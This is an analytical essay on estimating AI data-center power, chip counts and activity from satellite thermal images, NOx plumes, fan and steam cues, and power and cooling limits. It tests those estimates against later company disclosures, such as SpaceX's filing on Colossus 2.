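An analyst can't tell how many megawatts of heat a site is giving off from surface temperature alone, even if the temperature is accurate. For example, 60 chillers might together remove 108 MW of heat, each with a 30-square-meter top surface at 47 °C instead of 27 °C. The extra radiation from all 60 would be about 0.23 MW, or 0.2 percent of the heat. Fans blow nearly all the rest away as warm air, which the thermal camera can barely detect. To estimate how much heat the air carried off, the analyst needs to know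 how fast it was moving as well as how warm the metal was. A faster fan removes more heat and can leave the metal cooler.

### Why a busy cooling tower can look cool

The US Department of Energy's Savannah River National Laboratory built a model to estimate a cooling tower's heat output from thermal images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sponsored the work because sites suspected of making weapons of mass destruction often use cooling towers. The user enters the weather, the tower's dimensions and an estimate of the water flow. The software then tries different water temperatures until the surface temperature it calculates matches the one in the image (Aleman and Garrett, 2015, *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*).

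The laboratory's measurements show why brightness alone can mislead. At one tower with its fan on, the water cooled by 3.55 °C on average, but the air came out 1.2 °C cooler than it went in, because the heat had left as water vapor. With the fan off, the water cooled by only 1.31 °C, while the air came out 7.3 °C warmer. If the water flow was similar, the tower removed nearly three times as much heat with the fan on, even though its exhaust was cooler. The fan-off measurements were all from autumn, so weather probably explains part of the difference.

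The model works fairly well when given the true water temperature. At another tower, its average error was 0.6 °C on a temperature drop of about 3.2 °C, or 19 percent. A satellite estimate has to start from the image instead, and the camera usually can't separate the opening around the fan from the deck and the fan housing. When the camera is more than about 45 degrees from vertical, the housing typically hides the opening completely. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, 2009) notes that the radiation also has to pass through the tower's own warm, moist exhaust.

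Night images avoid some of these problems. During the day, the sun can heat a roof or idle equipment as much as running machinery would. Late at night, most of that heat has gone and surface temperatures change slowly, so a warm chiller is more likely to be running.

### From 100 m pixels to 3.5 m

Landsat satellites record surface temperature at about 100 m per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates heat in cities. Each pixel covers 10,000 square meters. If it contains ten chillers of 30 square meters each, all 20 °C warmer than their surroundings, its average temperature rises by only 0.6 °C, which is less than the difference that roof color can easily cause.

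The London company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5 m pixels, each about 1/800 the area of a Landsat thermal pixel. A chiller 12 m long and 2.5 m wide would be three or four SatVu pixels long and less than one wide, so a row of running chillers should appear as a warm band, without enough detail to count the units.

SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, gets its sharp thermal images partly by recording mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, compared with about 11 for Landsat. A mirror of the same size gives finer detail at shorter wavelengths. Hot objects also stand out more. Warming a surface from 27 to 37 °C increases its radiation by about 47 percent at 4 micrometers but only 15 percent at 11.

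During the day, a bright reflection can look like heat in a mid-wave infrared image, because sunlight contains a good deal of mid-wave infrared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that HotSat-2 can't measure absolute sea-surface temperatures because it lacks the pair of long-wave channels that other satellites use to correct for water vapor in the air. Its absolute temperatures on land are probably less accurate for the same reason. Comparing two chillers in one image is more reliable, since both are under the same air.

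Clouds block thermal infrared completely. They cover about 67 percent of the Earth's surface at any time, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026), and even thin cloud makes the ground look cooler than it is. No thermal camera can provide monitoring "regardless of weather", although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises it.

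Clouds can limit how often a satellite gets a usable thermal image. The Savannah River laboratory compared images of five nuclear power plants from the Multispectral Thermal Imager, an earlier American satellite with 20 m thermal pixels, with measurements on the ground. In about two years, the satellite produced 10 to 33 clear images of each plant's cooling system, according to Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*. One image every three to ten weeks is enough to notice that a building has started up, but not to follow its load from day to day.

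### The Rockdale image

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a Bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. Mining computers turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do, so the site is a reasonable stand-in for an AI data center. SatVu reported heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards in some parts of the site but not others, and inferred that the warm parts were active and the rest dormant. It suggested that similar images could show whether new phases of a campus were starting up as expected.

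The release gives no temperatures, no estimate in megawatts and no comparison with the site's electricity records. It doesn't name the site, though *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests it is the 700 MW mine that Riot Platforms runs in Rockdale. The image was about two years old when SatVu described it as showing "near-real-time activity". It came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1* gives the satellite's working life as June to December 2023.

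Warmth is good evidence that a transformer is active, but a lightly loaded transformer can be hard to tell from one that is merely connected. A transformer loses a small share of the power passing through it as heat, and most of that loss grows with the square of the load. At half load, this part of the heat falls to a quarter of its full-load level.

A cool building is weaker evidence that a site is dormant than a warm one is that it is running, because an image records a single moment. Bitcoin mines in Texas often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so a cool building at Rockdale could have been running that morning. AI data centers have less reason to stop and start, but an analyst would still want several images showing a cool hall before concluding that it was empty.

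Thermal images show only the temperature of a structure's outer surface, and an insulated roof can hide most of what is below it. Thomas Cobti, a SatVu vice president, says the images can reveal when cooling systems start or substations warm up. That is more plausible than his broader claim, made to Payload, that they show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure".

### What HotSat-2 has shown so far

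HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, according to *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's catalog. It crosses the equator northward at local noon and so southward at about midnight. The midnight passes are the useful ones for telling machinery from sun-warmed metal.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the first images on May 7. They show oil refineries in Cuba and India and a natural gas plant in Australia, but no data centers. SatVu photographed the Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The Cuban image is the best evidence of the three because an outside event supports it, but SatVu published it ten days after the announcement, so it wasn't a public prediction.

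SatVu also said that the Australian plant, Gorgon, was running at 50 percent of capacity. It didn't explain how it got this figure or compare it with the plant's records. Gorgon has three production lines, so counting the hot ones would give 33 or 67 percent. Either SatVu estimated each line's output from its temperature, which would be much harder, or the figure is rough.

HotSat-2 began commercial operations by late June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparison of its images with a data center's metered power. Scientists could make a similar comparison using archived HotSat-1 images, which the European Space Agency (ESA) has offered to outside researchers, for any site whose owner would share its 2023 electricity records.

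Older work on power plants suggests that thermal images may be able to track large changes in heat output. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports infrared images of the plume from a nuclear plant in Georgia as one of its reactors shut down. The plume's highest temperature changed visibly as the power fell, by about as much as an energy calculation for the tower implied. But a large reactor sheds more than 2,000 MW of heat, many times more than most data-center buildings, and the researchers knew what the plant was doing.

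### Nitrogen oxides from Colossus 2

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx) only while they burn fuel. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured NOx over the Southaven plant that powers xAI's Colossus 2. By August 2026 the plant had 69 temporary turbines with a total capacity of about 1,770 MW.

TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above the same part of the Earth, takes hourly daytime snapshots of the atmosphere over North America, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *From 22,000 Miles Up, This Satellite Tracks Airborne Health Threats* (2026). It measures nitrogen dioxide in pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. A whole power plant fits inside one pixel, so TEMPO can't distinguish individual turbines, but it can detect the pollution as it spreads downwind.

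The researchers first compared April to July 2025, before the plant started, with the same months of 2026. The average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 10 km rose by half. The highest values had been to the northeast, over Memphis, but in 2026 they were immediately north of the plant, in line with the average wind. Winds were about 15 percent weaker in 2026, too little to explain the change. Stack monitors at an older power station 1.5 km to the north recorded only about 20 kg of NOx per hour in both periods.

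To estimate the emission rate, the researchers averaged the hourly images over two-week periods, leaving out cloudy scenes and those with winds below 3 meters per second. A simple average would smear the plume in every direction, so they first rotated each image to make the wind point the same way. The plumes then lined up, and averaging canceled much of the random noise.

The city's own pollution remained in the picture. To remove it, they made a similar average for December 2024 to June 2025, scaled it to match the air upwind of the plant in each later period, and subtracted it. They then added up the nitrogen dioxide along lines across the plume, which gives kilograms per meter of its length, and converted the result to a rate:

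NOx rate = nitrogen dioxide across the plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for the nitric oxide that TEMPO doesn't measure. It is most accurate at middle distances from the plant. Close to the plant, much of the nitric oxide hasn't yet turned into nitrogen dioxide, and far away the nitrogen oxides have begun to turn into nitric acid. Both effects make the estimate too low, so the researchers averaged only the highest 20 percent of the estimates along each plume. Using the top 10 or 30 percent instead changed the result by less than 1 percent, which suggests that choosing the highest values didn't inflate it much.

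They also tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so the researchers multiplied the Southaven results by that number. The correction is large but was fairly consistent, and other studies of TEMPO have found errors in the same direction. The main doubt is whether it applies equally well at Southaven, because the seven plants were remote and the researchers had to remove the background differently for them.

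| Period | NOx, kg per hour | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, first detection | 530 | ±220 |
| Average after February 2026 | 870 | ±165 |
| August 2026, the peak | about 1,250 | ±235 |
| Expected under the March 2026 permit | 47 | |

The uncertainty of the average is probably overstated, because it includes the full scatter among 11 two-week estimates, and some of that scatter must be real growth in the plant's output.

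The average was about 19 times the permit figure, with a 95 percent range of 11 to 26. The permit figure assumes 41 permanent turbines with catalytic equipment that removes most of the NOx. The plant was still relying on temporary turbines, and in late July only 14 of the 69 had that equipment. The ratio therefore compares the actual plant with the one the state had approved, and doesn't mean that the permitted turbines exceeded their limit by a factor of 19.

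### Why NOx is a poor power meter

The study establishes that turbines were burning a lot of gas, which a count of turbines can't do. The emissions also lagged behind the arrival of new turbines, which suggests that xAI was running only part of the fleet. Converting the emissions into electricity requires another number:

Power generated = NOx per hour ÷ NOx per megawatt-hour

Gauld and colleagues give an emission rate of 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour for the turbines without catalytic equipment. They calculated it by dividing emissions of 870 kg per hour by the turbines' average capacity, 933.5 MW, which assumes that every turbine ran at full power all the time. Dividing the emissions by this rate therefore returns the assumed capacity, not a measure of actual output. If the turbines emitted 1.5 kg per megawatt-hour, they were generating only 580 MW. An independent estimate of output would need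 test data for each turbine model.

The researchers state that their method could not detect a plant emitting only the permit's 47 kg per hour. Single two-week estimates typically had errors of about 210 kg per hour, so a plant probably has to emit about 420 kg per hour to be clearly visible. The 41 permitted turbines have a capacity of 1,240 MW, so a plant with the same emissions per megawatt would need more than 10,000 MW to reach that level.

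Grid-powered data centers produce plumes only briefly, when operators test the backup generators. The pollution from making their electricity comes from power stations that may be hundreds of miles away and serve many other customers. Even at Southaven, exhaust is only a rough guide to computing at any one site, because the plant supplies the company's data centers on both sides of the state line, according to the Daily Memphian's *SpaceX power plant caused local emissions to jump, study finds*. (xAI is now part of SpaceX.) Outside North America, researchers would have to use satellites in lower orbits, which typically pass once a day, so they would need longer to collect enough clear images.

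### Fans, cars and steam

Ordinary images sometimes show signs of activity too. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored marks on many of the cooling fans at Meta's data center as strong evidence that two buildings were running. Most imaging satellites record the colors a fraction of a second apart. A spinning fan's blades move between recordings, so they leave smudges of red, green or blue in the combined image, while a stationary fan does not.

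Color pixels are usually about four times as wide as the advertised resolution, or 1.2 m in a 30 cm image, so a chiller fan may appear as a single tinted spot. These color marks indicate that a fan was turning but not how fast. Crews also run fans while testing a new cooling system, so marks on a few fans are weaker evidence that the site is running than marks on whole rows in several images.

At the same site, Epoch AI noted cars parked at the building entrances. Cars alone are weak evidence that a site is running, because construction crews bring many more of them than a working data center's staff. Their location is more useful, since people who work in a finished building park near its door, while construction workers tend to use temporary lots. The cars and the fans together are stronger evidence than either alone.

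Visible steam is good evidence that a site with cooling towers is running. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats it as clear evidence that two buildings were operating. The steam is a cloud of tiny water droplets that form when moist exhaust meets cooler air and evaporate as they mix with drier air. On a hot, dry afternoon, a tower at full load may produce no visible cloud, so the absence of steam is not evidence that the site is idle.

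The Savannah River laboratory has tested whether the heat from a cooling tower can be estimated from the size of its plume. Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, studied a 12-fan tower at a gas-fired power plant, where the heat output varied between 400 and 700 MW. They surrounded the tower with eight cameras, measured the volumes of 289 plumes, and calculated the heat from those volumes and the weather. Their average estimate was within 6 to 12 percent of the true average.

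Single estimates were much worse. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), reported errors of up to 118 percent. Guessing 550 MW every time, without looking at the steam, would have given errors of at most 38 percent. A neural network did far better, but its inputs included operating data from the plant, which an outside analyst wouldn't have. A satellite also captures the cloud from only one side at one moment, so for now analysts can use steam to tell whether a tower is working, but not to estimate its load.

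Drones can fly close enough to resolve cases where satellite images are inconclusive, if the law and the owner's neighbors allow it. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images for this and for identifying equipment. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) uses drone footage from Southaven as evidence that xAI was still running turbines there in February without the permits that federal rules require. Turbine exhaust leaves the stack at several hundred degrees Celsius, so a thermal camera at close range can easily distinguish a running turbine from one that is off.

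## How far buildings and power limit the number of chips

A data center can run only as many chips as its floor space, cooling and power supply allow. If analysts know which of these runs out first, they can set an upper limit on the number of chips without seeing any of them. At an AI data center, floor space almost never runs out first.

### Why floor area is a weak guide

The power that fits on a given floor depends on how much each rack draws, which liquid cooling has allowed to rise more than tenfold. An ordinary rack draws about 10 kilowatts (kW). One of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers can draw 10.2 kW, so a rack of four needs about 41 kW. According to Epoch AI, the first phase of Colossus 2 has about 110,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 chips, whose servers draw 210 MW. That is 1.9 kW per chip, or 137 kW for a rack of 72. The second phase uses the newer GB300 and works out to 144 kW per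 rack.

One building at Stargate Abilene covers 4.5 hectares and holds 50,000 chips in about 700 racks. At half a square meter each, the racks occupy less than 1 percent of that area. If each rack needs 3 square meters including aisles, the building would have room for 15,000. That many racks would draw 150 MW if they were ordinary 10 kW racks and nearly 2,000 MW if they were like the ones installed, compared with the 103 MW Crusoe reported for the building.

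Counting rows of racks before the roof goes on, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests, would not remove this uncertainty, because a row of 20 racks could draw 200 kW or nearly 3 MW.

Power per hectare varies widely between real sites too. Epoch AI measured several campuses by tracing the cleared land in free Sentinel-2 images and checking the result against blueprints and press reports. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* gives the projected power and land area of Stratos, a campus of about 60 buildings planned for rural Utah.

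| Site | Power | Main buildings | Whole site | MW per hectare of building | MW per hectare of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW (IT) | 7.3 ha | 39 ha | 47 | 8.7 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW (IT) | 36 ha | 350 ha | 23 | 2.4 |
| Stratos (planned) | 9,000 MW (total use) | Not known | 16,200 ha | Not known | 0.6 |

Colossus 1 has twice as much power per hectare of building as Abilene, although most of its chips are older and its racks draw less. A building's power density evidently depends on its layout at least as much as on its racks. Khazna announced 100 MW on a "footprint" of 10 hectares at Ajman. If the footprint covers only the building, Ajman will have about a fifth of Colossus 1's power per hectare of building, but if it covers the whole site, Ajman will have slightly more power per hectare of site than Colossus 1.

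Land area is the weakest guide to the number of chips, because owners also buy land for later phases and for power plants. It is also easy to exaggerate. The Federation of American Scientists describes Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana as almost the size of Manhattan, but Epoch AI traced the campus and measured 11 square kilometers, less than a fifth of Manhattan's area.

Building area still helps catch absurd results. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, estimates that a 10 MW facility occupies roughly 2,000 square meters, or 50 MW per hectare, which is close to the figure for Colossus 1. If a count of cooling units implies several times that density, the analyst has probably misidentified the equipment, as happened at Fairwater.

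### Power and cooling as the ceiling

Whichever is scarcer, the power supply or the cooling, sets the limit on running chips:

Usable IT power = the smaller of (IT power the supply can support) and (IT power the cooling can support)

Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 shows why an analyst should estimate both power and cooling. Epoch AI expects that by February 2027 the site will have enough generation for about 1,500 MW of IT power but enough permanent cooling for only about 1,390 MW. It forecasts 1,531 MW on the assumption that mobile coolers will make up the difference. Without them, the site could support about 9 percent less IT power than forecast.

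This ceiling applies only to chips that are running. An operator could store more chips in the same building without running them.

The limit on the number of chips is also slightly flexible, because an operator can set chips to draw less than their rated maximum power. If every server drew 80 percent of its rated power, the same supply could run 25 percent more servers. Each chip would be slower, but usually by less than 20 percent, because a chip's power use rises faster than its speed near the top of its range. A site can therefore have somewhat more computing capacity than its power supply and the chips' ratings suggest, if its owner is willing to buy the extra chips.

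### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts power into a number of chips with this formula:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's power rating for one AI chip. The server overhead accounts for everything else in the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the 10.2 kW server is 1,275 watts, so its server overhead is 1.82. The IT overhead is 1.14, the factor used for Abilene, and Epoch AI applies it to all chips. That brings the total for each H100 to about 1,450 watts.

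For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74, a factor it derived from the specifications of Nvidia's NVL72. Google and Amazon design their own servers, so their factors may well differ. If the true factor for a Google site were 1.5, the site would have 16 percent more chips than Epoch AI estimates.

Estimating a data center's power from its disclosed chips is more reliable than inferring it from cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but companies seldom disclose both the number and type of chips.

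For the first phase of Colossus 2, a company filing gives both the number of chips and their power, which Epoch AI takes to be the power of the servers alone. Adding the other IT equipment gives

210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW of IT power

Each GB200 chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100:

110,000 × 2.53 = about 278,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's product names make it easy to miscount GPUs by a factor of two. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor, but companies often use the name for a single GPU. The power figure indicates that the name means a single GPU in this case. Divided among 110,000 units, it gives 1.9 kW each, which is too little for a superchip rated at about 2.7 kW but about right for one GPU and its share of the server. Nvidia's data sheets also normally quote a speed that assumes "sparsity",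 a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. That figure is twice the speed most programs can use, so an analyst has to halve it for both chips before comparing them.

Now suppose that xAI had filled the same 239 MW with H100 servers:

239,000 kW ÷ (1.275 kW × 1.14) = about 164,000 chips

The 164,000 H100s would be 164,000 H100-equivalents by definition. The site would have about 50 percent more chips than it does now but 41 percent less computing capacity, and it could look the same from above.

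### Computing capacity per megawatt

Dividing a site's H100-equivalents by its IT power shows how much the type of chip affects computing capacity. The highest figure in the table is for a Google site north of London, described in Epoch AI's *Google Waltham Cross*. Each estimate of computing capacity depends on the chips listed in the last column, which are inferred for most sites.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW | Chips |
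|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Waltham Cross | 88 MW | 124,000 | 1,409 | TPU v6e |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | Nvidia |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 | Nvidia |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Google Lancaster, Ohio | 137 MW | 130,000 | 949 | TPU v5e and v6e |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | TPU v5e, v5p and v6e |
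| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 | Amazon Trainium |

The averages hide a much wider spread between buildings. At Omaha, Epoch AI gives every building 79 MW of IT power but very different amounts of computing capacity:

| Omaha building | Opening | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 506 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 608 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,405 |
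| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,848 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,076 |

The difference comes from the opening dates, because Epoch AI infers which chips a building holds from what its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It would assume a mix of TPU v6e and v7 for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

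Misdating a building's opening can therefore lead to a wrong estimate of its computing capacity. At Lancaster, the first building opened by January 2024 and the second in October 2025. They have almost the same power, but Epoch AI's figures work out to about 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first and 1,380 for the second. An analyst who assumed that both opened at the same time as the first would underestimate the second building's capacity by a factor of 2.7.

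The method also assumes that a company spreads its purchases fairly evenly, but Google may send its newest chips to a few sites and older ones to the rest. Analysts also can't easily tell when a company replaces the chips in an old building. Epoch AI has kept its estimate for Lancaster's first building at 35,000 H100-equivalents since the building opened. If Google refitted it with the chips assumed for the second building, it would have about 94,000 H100-equivalents with the same cooling towers.

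Epoch AI estimates which chips xAI owns by analyzing xAI's data centers, so using that estimate to infer what those data centers contain would be circular. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the parts of its ownership data that come from other sources.

Revisions to Epoch AI's figures suggest how uncertain the chip assumption is. Its estimate for Lancaster rose from 87,000 H100-equivalents (635 per megawatt) in an earlier version to 130,000 in the September 2026 version. The power stayed at 137 MW, so the increase presumably reflects a new assumption about the chips. The estimate grew by a factor of 1.49, which is larger than the factor of 1.4 within which Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to fall.

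Newer chips don't always provide more computing capacity per megawatt. The second phase of Colossus 2 added 278,000 H100-equivalents and needed 251 MW, so its GB300 chips have about 5 percent less capacity per megawatt than the GB200s in the first phase. Nvidia had concentrated on 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for serving models than for training them. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit performance, so they don't include gains in 4-bit performance.

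Koopmanschap and Barten use a common rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW. Actual H100s would need 14.5 MW of IT power, GB200s 8.6 MW and the chips at Waltham Cross 7.1 MW, so the rule is reasonable for current hardware. At the efficiency projected for Omaha's fifth building, the same computing capacity would need only 2 MW. An agreement that limited sites by their power would therefore have to lower the limit every few years to keep computing capacity constant.

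### The dispute over what images can establish

Heim and Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, accepted that large sites are visible in satellite images but doubted what the images could show about chips and power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they, Girish Sastry and others wrote that most data centers are easy to identify in overhead images, though some might be underground or inside other industrial plants. But finding an AI data center does not reveal which models it hosts, and most data centers mix AI with other work. Telling AI work from other work would require owners to report how their computers are used, which raises privacy concerns.

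The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images show little about the chips or how they are used, so the remaining disagreement is about how useful a broad estimate of capacity is.

At a peak PUE of 1.4, the estimated 200 to 500 MW at Colossus 1 would be enough for between 98,000 and 246,000 H100s. The Federation puts the actual number of GPUs at 200,000, which is within that range. An analyst could have used the range to rule out a claim of 20,000 chips or a million, but not to tell whether the site had 120,000 or 200,000.

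Actual capacity can be much lower than the ceiling, or even zero, for example when new halls are empty. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes a campus in Alabama where colored marks showed that a few of the first building's fans were turning. Construction was still in its final phase, and Epoch AI credited the campus with no IT power and no computing capacity. The fans were more likely being tested than cooling working servers.

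Commercial owners have a strong reason to fill a finished hall quickly, because they earn nothing on the construction cost until the chips arrive. In Epoch AI's cost model, that cost is $1.2 billion per 100 MW of IT power, and servers and networks add another $2.6 billion. A chip shortage could still delay installation, and a government that builds for strategic reasons might accept the cost of an empty hall.

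Underuse matters less for estimates of capacity than for estimates of how much computing a site did over several months. Epoch AI notes that average power draw is well below the maximum, but the idle chips are still there and their owner could use them. An analyst estimating past computing also needs to know the fraction of capacity in use, which image-based estimates of capacity don't measure.

Ordinary servers are a larger problem, since they also need power, cooling and backup generators. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1,000 MW, only about 500 MW of it for AI. An analyst who assumed all of it was for AI would overestimate the AI power by about a factor of two. High power in a small building suggests AI, because ordinary racks draw much less, but a large building could hold enough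 ordinary racks to draw the same power.

Cryptocurrency mines can cause an even larger error. Bitcoin machines can only do the calculation that mining requires, so they cannot run AI models. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a 700 MW mine at Rockdale, Texas. Unless it also holds other hardware, that mine has a computing capacity of zero H100-equivalents, while GB200 servers using the same power would provide more than half a million. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 government count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, about two-thirds of the IT power of all 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's database. They conclude that the size of an electrical load is not enough to identify AI.

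Analysts can often tell a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data center in other ways. Miners can stop during a power cut, so they have little need for rows of backup generators. Company filings also usually reveal the business. But a mine's owner may later convert the site to AI, and the most visible part of the power supply might not change because the grid connection is already there.

Satellite images are least useful for telling whether AI chips are training a model or serving users. The same servers can do both and can switch within hours, with no change to the building, the substation or the cooling equipment. Training a large model requires fast connections between many chips, but those are indoors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites could even separate AI data centers from others. They also expect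 that it would be difficult to classify the work from power consumption if a government were trying to disguise it. An occasional image provides far less information than a power meter. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to enter the building to check those limits.

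Heim and Pilz's doubts therefore apply to how chips are used as well as to their type. But the Federation is right that images can rule out large numbers of running chips, as long as the analyst has found all the cooling and power equipment and allows for the most efficient chips available at the time.

The ceiling applies only to a single site, though. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could let many data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each work as one. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, but none would use enough power to stand out. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centers.

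A chip registry would record the number and type of chips, which overhead images don't show, and power estimates from those images could be used to check its entries. A declaration of 110,000 GB200s would be consistent with a site that has 239 MW of IT power. If the same site had cooling and electricity for 480 MW, it could support about twice as many chips, and an inspector would have good reason to ask what the rest of the capacity was for.

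## How estimates compare with later disclosures

Companies sometimes disclose a site's power or number of chips after analysts have estimated them from images. These cases are the best check on the methods, but they are rare, and some apparent matches do not test the methods.

### What makes a fair test

An estimate can be tested against a disclosure only if it was published first and measures the same quantity. IT power and facility power, for example, can differ by 40 percent. The comparison must also use the original estimate, which is hard to find because Epoch AI corrects its database whenever a company reveals new information. The corrected entry then matches the disclosure, and the earlier error appears only in old copies of the database, dated articles and Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

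In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* notes that this number fits the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. The match doesn't test Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI opened its database the following month, when its analysts could already have known the number.

Disclosures also differ in the kind of capacity they describe. Installed capacity counts the chips in place, powered capacity counts those with enough electricity and cooling to run, and used capacity is the power the chips actually draw. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one needs. The figure excludes cooling and losses, and SpaceX states that it does not represent actual consumption.

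An infrared drone video of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, from August 31, 2026, shows that much of the equipment installed at a site may not be running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes a group of six tents that house servers, only four of which had bright roof vents. An analyst who counted all six tents would have overstated the number in operation by half. At the gas plant that supplies them, turbines rated at a combined 138.8 MW were running, or 69 percent of the plant's 200 MW.

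### The dispute over Colossus 2

SemiAnalysis published the first detailed estimate for Colossus 2 on September 16, 2025. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site as of August 22 and estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. On November 4, Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach 1 GW of facility power in February 2026.

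On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later, Epoch AI published a satellite image and an analysis. It found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity and concluded that the site could not run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. At 1.9 kW per chip, the servers alone would have needed about 1,050 MW. Epoch AI now expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

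xAI does not seem to have responded. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, quotes no reply from the company. It does report output from xAI's chatbot, Grok, suggesting that the launch might be phased, but that is not a company statement.

The company's own figures came four months later. SpaceX had bought xAI in February and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a disclosure document called an S-1. Willison (2026) quoted from the S-1 on May 20. The amended version of June 1, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, describes three phases at Colossus 2:

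| Phase | Chips | Power | Status in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | Online |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | Online |
| Next expansion | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Expected |

These figures contradict Musk's announcement, although the filing repeats the claim that xAI was first to build a gigawatt-scale training cluster. The two clusters online at Colossus 2 total 430 MW. SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of installed chips on March 31, but that figure covers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. Colossus 1 has more than 300 MW, so Colossus 2 had at most about 700 MW ten weeks after Musk called it a gigawatt cluster. He may have meant its planned size.

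The site capacities in the filing sum to less than its reported total. Colossus 1's 300 MW and Colossus 2's 430 MW make 730 MW, about 270 MW short. SpaceX reported 1.4 GW for the second quarter, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Adding the 400 MW expansion brings the sum to 1,130 MW, again about 270 MW short. If the gap came from SpaceX installing part of the expansion early, it should have closed by June. More likely, the total includes equipment besides the servers, or chips that the filing does not list.

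### Which estimates passed

SemiAnalysis correctly estimated the number of chips in the first cluster eight months before the filing. Its estimate of 200 MW of cooling was also good, though about 16 percent below the roughly 239 MW that the whole cluster needs. The estimate is only 5 percent below the company's figure of 210 MW, but that figure appears to cover only the servers. The chip count may not be a pure test of image analysis, because Ontiveros and colleagues do not show how they derived it from cooling and were also following Musk's posts.

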